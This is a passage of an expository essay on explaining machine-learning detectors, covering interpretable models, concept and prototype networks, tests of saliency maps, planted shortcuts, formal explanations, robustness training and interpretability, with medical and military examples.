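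TabArena includes only tables in which a random split into training and test rows is appropriate, so it doesn't measure what happens under distribution shift. It also can't measure what people learn by reading a model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. She reports that her team corrected errors in the data because they could read the models, and that this improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. This is her own account of one project, but the asthma case makes it believable.

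*Evaluating Explanation Methods* draws a different lesson from its gap of 0.017. It reports that a new predictor built only from a black box's explanations loses little accuracy, so users could keep the black box and still learn most of what a readable model would have shown. That is a reasonable choice if average performance is what matters, but it doesn't address Rudin's worry about cases in which the explanation is wrong and nobody knows it.

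### Concepts and prototypes in images

An image has no columns labelled "length" or "lung collapse", so designers of readable image models have a network produce something similar. In a concept bottleneck model, a network scores the image on concepts that people have named, and a second, usually simple, step turns those scores into the output. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020), who introduced the name, graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that score and get a new grade.

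A prototype network compares parts of an image with parts of training images. Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built one in 2019 to identify birds. It might compare a bird's head with the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in one training photograph and its throat with the throat in another. The network describes each part by a list of learned features. If *d* is the distance between two lists,

similarity = log [ (*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + 0.0001) ]

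so a *d*² of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4 and a *d*² of 10 gives 0.1. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the score for each species.

These designs lose little accuracy on ordinary photographs. On a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues' concept model was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. When Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six networks, the change in accuracy on the same collection ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 2.9. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, argues from such results that Rashomon sets in computer vision also contain interpretable networks.

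The evidence from mammography is mixed. Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues (2021) built a prototype network that classifies the edges of breast masses, and found no loss of accuracy compared with a black box trained on the same data. Shreyasi Pathak and colleagues (2024) tested three prototype models on three public collections of mammograms. The models were competitive with black boxes, but the prototypes often fell short in relevance and purity. Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2024) simplified Mirai, an opaque network that estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer, so that the score depended only on differences between the left and right breasts. On about 210,000 mammograms, the simplified model had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.71.

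Published comparisons for military sensors are older and simpler. Joseph O'Sullivan and colleagues (2001) used templates to classify the ten vehicles in the MSTAR radar collection. Each template records how strongly every pixel typically reflects for one vehicle at one angle, and the program picks the template that makes the image most probable. It was right about 97% of the time, only two points below modern networks. But MSTAR is an easy test, and a more informative one would try templates on the new terrains where Shaya's network fell to 22.8%.

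Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski (1988) trained models to tell a metal cylinder from a rock by the energy of the sonar echo in 60 frequency bands. A weighted sum of the bands classified 73.1% of test echoes correctly, and a small neural network 90.4%. The collection had only 208 echoes, and an additive model with pair terms might close some of the gap. Still, even a signal recorded as a neat table of numbers can be too complicated for the simplest readable models.

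### Whether the readable part is the part that matters

Concept and prototype models become readable only after a network has processed the pixels, and that step is as opaque as before.

A concept model's scores can also carry information that the concepts' names don't suggest, a problem known as leakage. For example, a pneumonia detector could score the concept "pale patch in the lung" at 0.7 when a patch appears on an ordinary X-ray and 0.9 when one appears on an X-ray from a portable machine. A doctor would read both scores as "yes", but the final step can use the difference to raise the pneumonia score for patients X-rayed on the portable machine.

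Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They gave a model two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and asked it to decide whether digits were odd or even, using only images that showed neither. The true values of the concepts were therefore useless, but the model was right about 69% of the time because its scores for them carried other information about the digits.

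Designers can reduce leakage, but they lose either some accuracy or a complete readable account. When Koh and colleagues trained the final step on the true concepts instead of the network's scores, so that it could not learn to use hidden differences between the scores, accuracy on birds fell from 80.1% to 76.0%. Marton Havasi and colleagues (2022) proposed rounding each concept to yes or no and adding a separate channel for whatever the concepts leave out. This recovers accuracy by letting part of the output depend on information outside the named concepts, so the readable account no longer covers everything.

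Even without leakage, a concept score may respond to features unrelated to the concept. Naveen Raman and colleagues (2023) found that in many models, changing parts of an image that had nothing to do with a concept also changed its score. In the pneumonia detector, the "pale patch" score could partly reflect whether the image came from a portable machine, and the label would hide that error.

Prototypes have a similar weakness. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could lead a prototype network to match parts that look nothing alike to people, and that ordinary image compression could also distort the network's similarity scores. Mikołaj Sacha and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the features for one part of an image usually also depend on pixels outside it, so the box around a sparrow's head may not contain everything the network used.

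Rudin argues that the network actually computes these similarities, whereas a heat map is produced afterwards by other software. She is right, and this is an advantage. The designers have also tried to bring the similarities closer to what people see. In Barnett's mammography model, radiologists outlined the relevant tissue on some images, and training penalised prototypes that responded elsewhere. Chiyu Ma, Rudin and colleagues (2023) show several image parts for each prototype so that a viewer can work out what they have in common. These steps make accidental matches less likely, but they don't define what the network counts as similar.

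The bird network has about 2,000 prototypes. Even with all of them, the weights and a new photograph, a trained person could not work out the network's answer, because nobody can calculate by eye how similar the photograph is to the prototypes. The network therefore has no full explanation in the sense used here. The simplified version of Mirai has the same problem. It can show where the left and right breasts differ, but it measures the difference with features that Mirai's network learned.

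The readable layer is still useful. A doctor can check a claim such as "there is a bone spur here" against the X-ray, and an engineer can tell whether a wrong grade came from a misread image or from how the model weighted the features it detected.

### Detectors with a few meaningful inputs

Rudin's objection succeeds for detectors that receive a modest number of measurements with clear meanings and predict a noisy outcome. Examples include credit scoring and predicting the risk of rearrest or of death from pneumonia. A lender that uses an opaque model for a table of 23 features does so by choice, and should at least be able to say how much accuracy it would lose with a readable one. A loss of 0.017 in AUC could still matter to a large bank, but using an opaque model to avoid that loss would be a business decision, not a limit on what people can explain.

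Some military detectors could probably be simple enough to read as well. A missile-warning system or a battery like the Patriot works from its sensors' measurements of brightness, speed, height and angle of descent. A program could learn a rule list or a few curves from these measurements, and officers could read the rules or curves before the system went into service. The data are secret, so outsiders can't test how accurate such a program would be.

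The objection has not succeeded for detectors that must find their own features in pixels or raw signals, such as the launcher detector and the pneumonia detector that reads X-rays. Readable versions are sometimes nearly as accurate, but people can read only the last step of their computation.

The boundary depends partly on who interprets the images. The 46 features in Caruana's pneumonia model include "lung infiltrate", "pleural effusion" and several other findings from chest X-rays. People had already examined the X-rays and recorded these findings, so the model only had to weigh them. If a network identified the findings instead, the additive model would be just as readable, but any explanation of a patient's risk could be traced back only as far as the network's output.

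## What a partial explanation has to state

A detector that finds its own features in pixels can have only a partial explanation, which answers a stated question over a stated range of inputs with a known error. Readers need to know how far such an explanation goes before they can use it safely. The limits on explanation suggest five things it has to state:

1. The question it answers, and who is asking. No short account of a complex detector can answer every question, so the writer has to choose one. The answer must use terms the asker recognises, which excludes features nobody has named. A narrow question helps, because an explanation limited to some region of inputs can be much simpler than one of the whole system and still be accurate there, as Rao shows.
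2. The inputs for which it holds, and the version of the detector. A gradient or a list of SHAP values for one image guarantees little about the next image, and a retrained detector with the same accuracy may rely on a different cue.
3. How often it is wrong, measured by running the detector. Any account simpler than the detector is wrong about some input, and readers cannot tell a faithful account from a merely convincing one by looking at it.
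4. The conditions under which people should not rely on the detector. A detector can be confidently wrong at a new hospital or on new terrain even if the explanation of it is faithful.
5. A check that someone else can run. A bank that refuses a loan also chooses the reasons it gives, and several conflicting accounts can fit the same network.

### NIST's four principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar list. An explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (the principle called "explanation"). The intended audience should understand those reasons ("meaningful"), and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy"). The system should operate only under the conditions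 it was designed for and only when it is confident enough ("knowledge limits").

The two lists largely agree. "Meaningful" depends on who is asking and why, and "explanation accuracy" means the same as faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues separate it from decision accuracy because a system can accurately explain a wrong answer. But none of the four principles requires an explanation to state which cases it covers, so an explanation could satisfy all four without telling an analyst whether it applies to the next image. The principles also don't require a check by an outsider, although Phillips and colleagues do review ways of evaluating explanations.

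The lists also treat limits differently. NIST wants the system itself to recognise them. A bird classifier should report that it found no bird when shown an apple, and that it can't name the species when a picture of a bird is too blurred. Learned detectors are often bad at this. In the experiments by Awais and colleagues, a common measure of uncertainty was about as good as chance at identifying unfamiliar types of ship. People therefore have to write down in advance the limits they know about. *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (2020), an earlier NIST paper, gives the example of a face recognition system designed for frontal images, which should refuse to compare two faces seen from the side.

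### What different people need to know

Sheh and Monteath sort explanations by source, depth and scope. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, while a post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards by something else. Depth has three levels. An explanation of a launcher detector's output might identify what mattered ("the outline of the object"), describe how it mattered ("outlines longer than ten metres raise the score"), or trace this back to training ("most launchers in the training images were that long"). Scope separates explanations that justify particular decisions from those that teach someone how the system behaves in general.

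These dimensions describe the kind of explanation someone gets, not its quality. They are most useful for deciding what to ask for, since people in different positions have different questions.

| Who asks | Typical question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where will it fail, and what should we change? | Tests on many inputs, and facts about the training data |
| Operator | Should I distrust this alarm? | One or two known causes of error that the operator can look for |
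| Investigator | Why did it flag this object that night? | The stored image, the exact version, and the results of rerunning it with changes |
| Affected person | Was this decision about me right, and can I change it? | A rule or counterfactual that the person can check and dispute |

Sheh and Monteath set the strictest requirements for explanations given to investigators, which must be introspective and go back to the training data. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, investigators also want to know where else it will make that mistake. For everyday users, such as someone surprised by a service robot, they think a plausible explanation may be better than a true one that is harder to accept. A plausible but false explanation may be harmless when a robot has taken the long way round a building, but it could make a false alarm more convincing to an operator who has to decide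 whether to believe the alarm.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, imagines a submarine officer who sees a vessel that the software cannot classify as civilian or military. When the white paper's researchers tried a real network on a photograph of a whaling ship, it gave 28% to "training ship", which they count as fairly civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat". In the story, a heat map shows that the front of the vessel counted towards "military". The officer zooms in, sees a whaling harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

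The officer identified the boat by looking at it. The heat map helped by suggesting where to look, which it could have done even if it did not accurately show what drove the network's score. The white paper also treats the map as evidence that the harpoon raised the military score. To test that, a developer could paint the harpoon out of the image and run the network again. The software in the story logs what the officer saw and clicked, which would help an investigator. The crew of the fishing boat, who had the most to lose, would never see an explanation.

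### Scrambling the network

Erasing part of an image and rerunning the detector tests one heat map. Researchers have also developed tests for whole methods of drawing them.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the heat map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change. They measured the change partly by rank correlation, which compares how the pixels rank by importance in the two maps. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

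Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps produced by the plain gradient and by Grad-CAM, a popular method that traces the score back to the last convolutional layer and gives a coarse map of regions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a trained network.

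The results for integrated gradients show why looking at the maps isn't enough. After several layers had been scrambled, the map of a bird still looked like a bird. But the pixels that had counted for the answer were now mixed up with those that had counted against it, and the rank correlation that distinguished between the two fell to about zero almost at once.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, so an analyst could easily have thought the map made sense.

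Passing these tests proves little, because a program that scattered dots at random, using the weights as its seed, would pass both. Failing them may not be conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. When an image contains only one object, perhaps any map has little else to highlight.

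*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects in an image, which is closer to what a launcher detector does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the scrambling test to a newer type of network that is designed to show which patches of an image it used. The network's maps changed substantially, which supports the conclusion that they depend on the weights. The paper concludes that the maps show what the model really sees, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

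### Planting a shortcut

A stronger test requires a network whose reasons are known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such networks by planting a shortcut in the training images. In one experiment, networks learned to estimate a child's age group from hand X-rays, and the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. In other experiments, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a slightly blurred background.

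To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how many it then moved to the class associated with the shortcut. They called a network "spurious" if it moved more than 85% of the images, and "normal" if it moved fewer than 10% for every shortcut and class. For a spurious network and an image with the tag, the correct heat map highlights only the tag. They scored each method by how similar its heat map was to the correct one, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0.

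On hand X-rays, three of the four heat-map methods scored about 0.66 and guided backpropagation scored 0.81, so the maps picked out the tag. But they also tended to do so for normal networks, which ignored it. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for networks that used the tag and 0.76 for networks that didn't. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

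Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew about the possible shortcuts and others did not. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, people without explanations gave a median of 4 in both groups. Explanations lowered this to 3, still short of rejection, among those who did not know about the shortcuts. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly the output depends on a concept shown in example images. Someone has to suspect a shortcut, such as hospital tags, before they can use TCAV to test for it.

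Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information may be in the explanations even if people can't see it. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple artificial images. They then trained a program to distinguish the two groups using only their explanations. The program correctly classified networks it had not seen 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the shortcut and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

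That is a real signal, but it doesn't solve the problem of unknown shortcuts. The program learned from networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect, so an engineer would have to know the shortcut to train the program. An engineer who knew the shortcut could just add it to some images and see whether the output changed.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers often compare heat maps with what doctors would mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays and used their outlines as the correct answer. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, to show how closely people agree. The researchers turned heat maps from seven methods into outlines and measured their overlap with the correct ones, dividing the area inside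 both outlines by the area inside at least one. If two outlines cover 100 pixels each and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The researchers also counted a hit whenever the brightest point of a map lay inside the correct outline.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% lower, but Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two of the ten findings. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but only 36% of Grad-CAM's maps for them had their brightest point on the device.

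Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a poor map comes from the network or the method. If a network recognises patients with pacemakers from something else in the image, a faithful map should highlight that feature rather than the pacemaker. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures whether the network and the map together point to the place a doctor would choose. This is useful to know, but it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

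*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much better agreement for Grad-CAM, with an average overlap of 0.72 on 912 images and hits on 91%. The task was different, and high agreement does not by itself make the maps faithful. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network meant to remove the ambiguity. It judges an X-ray patch by patch, so the map comes from the network's own calculation, and if the map misses the finding, the fault lies in the network. This network was almost as accurate as an ordinary one on the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues used (an AUC of 0.907 against 0.908), and the gap was slightly larger on a longer list of 14 (0.902 against 0.911).

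Many studies have no expert outlines against which to check their explanations. *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* shows Grad-CAM maps for tissue images but states that it cannot measure their overlap with expert outlines, because its datasets label only whole images. Researchers could still have tested the maps by scrambling the model's weights or erasing parts of the images, since neither test needs outlines. An explanation should state when nobody has measured its error.

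### Letters on X-rays of COVID-19 patients

Explanations have also exposed serious faults. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. On images from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

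The researchers used heat maps to look for the reason. Some highlighted the lungs, which would have been reassuring alone. Many also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, and arrows that authors had drawn on their figures. The researchers then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs as a radiologist might expect, but it also added and removed markers and altered the edges of the image.

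DeGrave and colleagues settled the matter with an experiment. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image raised the odds too, so the networks had also learned how patients were positioned.

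This success doesn't contradict the failures of heat maps on planted shortcuts, because the markers were visible and had a name, the researchers had good reason to suspect the data, and they treated the maps as leads to test. The explanations also revealed possible shortcuts that testing at another hospital could miss. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images, so a detector that relied on either might keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital for the wrong reason.

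John Zech and colleagues (2018) had found similar reliance on the hospital in networks that detect pneumonia. They pooled X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could tell which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking patients by hospital system alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.86. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Hospitals can check for such a cue once someone has named it.

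### An explanation of a launcher detector

Suppose engineers suspect that a launcher detector relies on the ground around the vehicle, as Shaya's network did. A partial explanation with all the required parts might read as follows. All the details and numbers are invented.

- Question: An analyst who orders second satellite passes asks whether an alarm depends on the vehicle or on the ground beneath it.
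- Answer: On open ground it nearly always depends on the vehicle. On concrete pads it often depends on the pad.
- Range: Version 4.2 of the detector, with images from one type of radar satellite at a resolution of one metre, looking down at 30 to 45 degrees, over desert and farmland, and vehicles without nets.
- Measured error: Engineers took 400 alarms from images they had kept out of training and moved each vehicle, with its radar shadow, to different open ground. The alarm persisted for 332 of the 340 vehicles from open ground (98%) and 36 of the 60 from concrete pads (60%). When they cut out each vehicle and pasted it back in the same place, 396 of the 400 alarms persisted, so the cutting and pasting did little harm.
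- When not to rely on the detector: In woodland and towns, where it found only 31% of launchers in tests. Over concrete pads, analysts should look for other evidence, because the detector also flagged 45 of 500 empty pads. After any retraining, the engineers have to repeat all the tests.
- Check: Another team can collect its own alarms, choose its own backgrounds and repeat the test without seeing the detector's parameters. If fewer than 95% of the alarms from open ground persist, the explanation is wrong.

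Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so a vehicle pasted into a new scene still carries echoes from its old surroundings. Pasting the vehicle back in the same place cannot reveal this problem, so some of the lost alarms may be due to the editing. The second team could reduce this doubt by taking radar images of one truck on several kinds of ground.

The analyst can learn from the explanation to be wary of alarms over concrete, but not whether any object is a launcher. An alarm that depends entirely on the vehicle may still come from a fuel truck, so the analyst also needs to know how often such alarms are correct. The explanation doesn't identify which part of the vehicle matters, because the engineers moved each vehicle as a whole. It also doesn't cover new types of launcher or decoys, because the test included only vehicles that had already set off the detector.

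A developer would want to know why the detector responds to concrete, and counting the training images might answer that. If most of the launchers stood on concrete pads and hardly any other vehicles did, the remedy would be to add pictures of fuel trucks on pads. Someone investigating a single false alarm could not rely on the 98%, because it is an average, but could move that vehicle and run the stored version of the detector again.

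The unit would probably want to keep the explanation secret. Phillips and colleagues warn that explanations can expose a system's vulnerabilities, and an adversary who read this one would know to hide launchers in woodland and park fuel trucks on concrete pads. The second team would therefore have to come from inside the military, or at least hold a security clearance.

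## Research methods that could supply partial explanations

The engineers in the launcher example found their explanation by testing a suspicion, and its 98% figure is an average over a few hundred alarms. Researchers are working on methods that could prove a claim about a detector instead of testing it on a sample, or find a cause that nobody suspected. Four lines of work are developed enough to compare: proofs about single outputs, training that makes a detector's output change smoothly as its input changes, analysis of a network's internal features, and detectors built partly from knowledge that people already have.

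### Proofs about a single output

A formal explanation is a set of input features that settles the output whatever the other features do. Let *f* be the detector, *x* the input, and *R* the range of inputs under consideration. A set *S* of features is a formal explanation of *f*(*x*) if

for every *x*′ in *R*: if *x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

This is a perfect anchor, backed by a proof. The usual software for finding anchors tests random variations of the input and accepts a rule if nearly all the variations that satisfy the rule get the same output. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked two such sampling methods on three collections of small images. At most 25% of either method's explanations guaranteed the output on any collection.

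The set of all features is always enough to determine the output, so researchers look for a small set that is also enough. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for any object with at least 2 points. An object gets 2 points for being long, 1 for being bright, and 1 for having vehicle tracks leading to it. For an object with all three features, "long" is enough to trigger the alarm. "Bright" and "tracks" together are also enough, though neither is enough alone. Both sets are minimal, meaning no feature can be dropped, but only "long" is a minimum explanation, one with the fewest features possible. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a similar three-feature case.

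The standard procedure finds a minimal explanation by deletion:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, and have a solver check whether any values of the freed features could change the output.
3. If none could, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

If the program tries to free "long" first, it succeeds but must then keep "bright" and "tracks". If it tries "tracks" first and then "bright", it keeps only "long". The order therefore determines which true explanation the user gets and how long that explanation is.

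For a network, the solver can do its check by passing ranges through the layers instead of single numbers. Bassan and colleagues work through a tiny network with three inputs, each between 0 and 1. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives 15 points to class 1 and 46 to class 2. They then fix the second and third inputs and let the first vary. One hidden unit adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the rest of the network puts class 1 between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the network chooses class 2 whatever the first input is. If they had overlapped, the check would have been inconclusive, because this kind of calculation overestimates the ranges. The solver would then have to split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can double with every unit that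 might be on or off.

This exponential growth is apparently unavoidable in the worst case. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding a smallest explanation is easy for a weighted sum with a threshold, which only requires ranking the features by importance. For decision trees the problem is already NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every tree. For neural networks it belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because the solver must find a set that works for every value of the remaining features. Approximation doesn't help in general. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that it is just as hard to find an explanation within a factor of roughly √*n* of the shortest, where *n* is the number of features (a factor of about 28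 for an image of 784 pixels). *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) adds that for some definitions there is no fast general method for finding even a minimal explanation of a network, unless the conjecture that P differs from NP is false.

These are worst cases, and solvers do handle real networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) covers the largest network in this group, with 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 units that can switch on or off. The images in the table are handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and photographs of 32 by 32, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

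| Study and images | Freed pixels may vary by | Pixels kept in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues, digits | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | limit of 100 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues, photographs | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | limit of 1,000 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, photographs | 0.008 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues, digits | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
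| De Palma and colleagues, photographs | 0.06 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

De Palma and colleagues' figures for the large network are averages over three images each. The 548 pixels come from one configuration of Boumazouza and colleagues' method. The full version of that method kept 783 pixels, which is odd because its extra step can only free more pixels. The averages may cover different images, which could explain the discrepancy.

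A person learns very little from an explanation that keeps more than half the image. Part of the excess comes from the solver, which has to keep any pixel it runs out of time on, to be safe. De Palma and colleagues therefore report undecided pixels separately. For the digits, the solver found a change of output for 207 of the 457 pixels and ran out of time on the other 250 or so.

The narrow range is a more serious problem for image detectors. A variation of 0.001 is a quarter of one grey level, and even 0.06 is only 16 levels out of 255. A proof that the alarm survives such changes does not show that it would survive a second satellite pass or a different X-ray machine. Widening the range makes the explanation longer. An X-ray at a typical working size of 224 by 224 pixels also has 49 times as many pixels as these photographs, and each pixel may need its own check.

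Formal explanations suit tables of data much better. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) uses a small boosted-tree model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model predicted that one man did not. This prediction has two minimal explanations: his bachelor's degree together with his working week of at most 40 hours, and his degree together with his marital status. Any record that contains either pair gets the same prediction, whatever its other features are. LIME and SHAP both assigned some importance to his relationship status within the household, which is in neither pair.

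A lender could give a refused applicant such a statement, though it may be long. Yu and colleagues explain that the solver has to allow for combinations of values that never occur in practice, such as a retired child, and may keep extra features only to rule those out.

Stating an explanation in terms of something larger than pixels can also shorten it. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. In the paper's illustration, a network classifies a bird as a royal penguin, with scores of 115 for royal and 47 for emperor, and the explanation is "royal beak", with a similarity of 8. But another image could match the beak equally well and match two emperor features more strongly, raising the emperor score to 137 and leaving royal at 115. The network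 would then classify the bird as an emperor penguin even though the same explanation still applied. The paper's method adds similarities to the explanation until no such image is possible. The proof starts from the network's internal description of the image, so it doesn't cover how the network detected a beak.

### Training for smoothness

De Palma and colleagues could handle a network with 17.2 million parameters partly because its makers had trained it to resist small changes, which makes proofs easier. The same kind of training could help ordinary explanations, since a detector's gradient is informative only if it doesn't change too quickly nearby.

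Adversarial training is one of the two main ways engineers make a neural network resist small changes to its input images. A program looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image with the original label. This usually works, but it doesn't prove that the network will withstand every small change, because a better search might find a more damaging one.

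The alternative is to build a Lipschitz-bounded network, whose score can change by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and engineers can compute the most that matrix can stretch distances. Multiplying these factors across all the layers gives a valid *L*. Three layers that each stretch distances by at most 2 give *L* = 8, and if engineers keep every factor at or below 1, *L* is at most 1. An alarm with a score of 0.8 and a threshold of 0 is then certain to persist up to a distance of 0.8, and engineers don't need a solver to prove it.

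Training a network to be robust reduces its accuracy. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, to withstand changes of up to 8 grey levels in every pixel value. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and an attack within that limit still reduced it to 45.8%. Networks trained so that a solver can verify their resistance lose more accuracy. The best classify about 80% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when the limit is 2 grey levels, and a little over half when it is 8.

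Kai Hu and colleagues (2023) extended Lipschitz bounds to ImageNet, a dataset of ordinary-sized photographs. Their network classified roughly 46% of the test images correctly, and for roughly 35% it could also guarantee that no change to the image within a distance of 0.14 would alter the answer. By comparison, ResNet-50 classifies about 76% correctly. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and brightening each by less than a tenth of a grey level is enough to reach a distance of 0.14.

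A bound on the slope stabilizes a network's verdict but not the explanation, since the gradient can still jump at the sharp edges where the network's flat pieces join. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) exploited this by altering images imperceptibly so that the heat maps showed whatever pattern they chose, while the network's output hardly changed. They traced the problem to curvature and reduced it by rounding off the edges. Suraj Srinivas and colleagues (2022) trained networks with much lower curvature than usual and reported accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks. Stabilizing gradients may therefore sacrifice much less accuracy than guaranteeing verdicts.

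Smoothness also changes what a network learns. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow outlines that people can see, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. This fits the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues with mislabelled photographs. A network that has to ignore faint changes can't use the faint patterns that help predict the class, so it loses some accuracy.

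But a smoothly trained network can still use plainly visible shortcuts. Suppose the marks of a portable X-ray machine cover 500 pixels and change each from black to white. The marked image is then √500, or about 22, away from the unmarked one, so even a network with *L* = 1 may change its score by up to 22. Smooth training would make a heat map of the marks more stable, but it would not stop the network from using them.

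### Features and circuits inside vision networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a network uses to produce its output. For vision networks, they usually begin with one internal unit. They collect the images that activate it most, guess what it detects, and read the weights that connect it to earlier units. Then they switch units off and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

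Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) did this with InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One unit responded to cars, and they could see from its weights that it did so by detecting windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The team later studied curve-detecting units in enough detail to write weights by hand that did much the same job.

Some of the best evidence that such units matter comes from a study by David Bau and colleagues (2020), funded in part by the Explainable AI programme that DARPA, the American military's research agency, began in 2017. They studied a network that recognises types of scene, and labelled each unit by comparing where it was active with maps of objects in the images. For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to things such as snow and mountain tops. When they switched off those four units out of 512, the network's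 accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81% to 64%. Switching off the top 20 brought it close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all scene types barely fell.

Individual units are often hard to label with a single concept. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Networks apparently represent more features in a layer than it has units, by encoding each feature as a pattern of activity across several units.

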